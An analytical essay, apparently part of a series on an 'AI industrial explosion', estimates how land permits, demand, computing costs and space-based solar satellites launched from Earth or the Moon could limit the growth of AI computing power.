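Getting permission to use land is likely to limit solar power before the amount of land does. When Dwarkesh Patel asked Musk in a 2026 interview why AI companies wouldn't cover Nevada in solar panels before going to space, Musk replied that they would have to get permits. At the spacing of the Southwest design, panels across all of Nevada would supply about 2.9 TW, or four-fifths of the world's current electricity use. The same design would need about 7% of the world's land to reach 100 TW, and much of the sunny, flat land already has farms, towns or wildlife on it.

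Shulman expects building to go ahead anyway. He acknowledges that wealthy cities restrict construction at great cost, but notes that China and Dubai have built whole cities very quickly and that governments allow more construction when the rewards are greater.

Rivalry between countries could also weaken restrictions. Binder imagines two countries of equal size whose economies could each grow at a continuous rate of 80% a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will produce more than twice as much as the other after two years. A government that cared about military power would find it hard to accept falling that far behind.

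This is a good argument that some country would allow very fast growth, but a weaker one that growth would continue to the physical ceiling. A country can change its own planning laws, but it can't put solar panels on another country's land without consent or a war. People would also resist losing the land that grows their food, unless the machine economy could feed them some other way.

### Demand

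Customers might not want that much computing. Altman says an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. At that rate, 60 TW, the output from 1% of the world's land, could answer about six queries a second for every person on Earth. People couldn't read that many answers, so nearly all the demand would have to come from AI systems and robots working on their own.

The price of computing would also have to fall a long way. At today's $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt, 60 TW of computing would cost at least $600 trillion a year, or ten times what all the world's workers earn. If the price fell to the cost of the electricity, as Altman predicts, the bill would be much smaller. Philipps and Warmuth put the cost of power from large solar plants at about 4 euro cents per kWh, which makes it

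60 TW × 8,760 hours × €0.04 per kWh ≈ €21 trillion a year

Customers could plausibly pay that if AI did a large share of the world's work.

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* asked whether consumers could afford the output if robots pushed down wages while the AI boom raised the price of energy and materials. Owners of robots and land would still have money to spend, and so would governments that taxed them, but they might not spend it on ever more computing. Shulman estimates that one person's share of the energy could power computing worth over $50 billion a year at today's wages for skilled work. That figure overstates the computing's value, because the price of such work would collapse once it became so plentiful.

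### Moving the ceiling into space

Solar panels in space would need no land and could capture sunlight that misses the Earth. Musk notes that the Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's energy. Shulman puts the energy available in the rest of the solar system at about two billion times the Earth's budget, enough for another 31 doublings. If computing doubled every year, it would reach even that ceiling within decades.

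Musk wants to harness a millionth of the Sun's output. He told Patel that this would be roughly 100,000 times the electricity people generate today, give or take a factor of ten. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the actual figure is about 100 million times.

The next limit would be how fast companies could launch satellites. Musk thinks rockets from Earth could launch about 1 TW of AI satellites a year before fuel became a problem. If each satellite lasted five years, the total would level off at about 5 TW, somewhat more than the world's electricity use in 2025.

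To go further, he proposes making satellites on the Moon and launching them with a mass driver, an electromagnetic track that throws cargo into space without a rocket. He thinks it could launch about 1,000 TW of satellite capacity a year. With the same five-year life, the satellites would supply 5,000 TW, slightly less than Binder's panels would supply if they covered all the land on Earth. Supplying much more would take longer-lasting satellites, more mass drivers, or factories elsewhere in the solar system.

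The Moon's soil contains plenty of silicon for solar cells and aluminum for radiators. Musk would at first send the chips from Earth, because they are light, and perhaps make them on the Moon later. He says power is the limit for large data centers on the ground, but chips will be the limit once AI moves into space. He is most worried about memory. If a mass driver launched 1,000 TW of satellites a year, they would need about 50,000 times the chip capacity, measured in gigawatts, that the industry produced in 2025.
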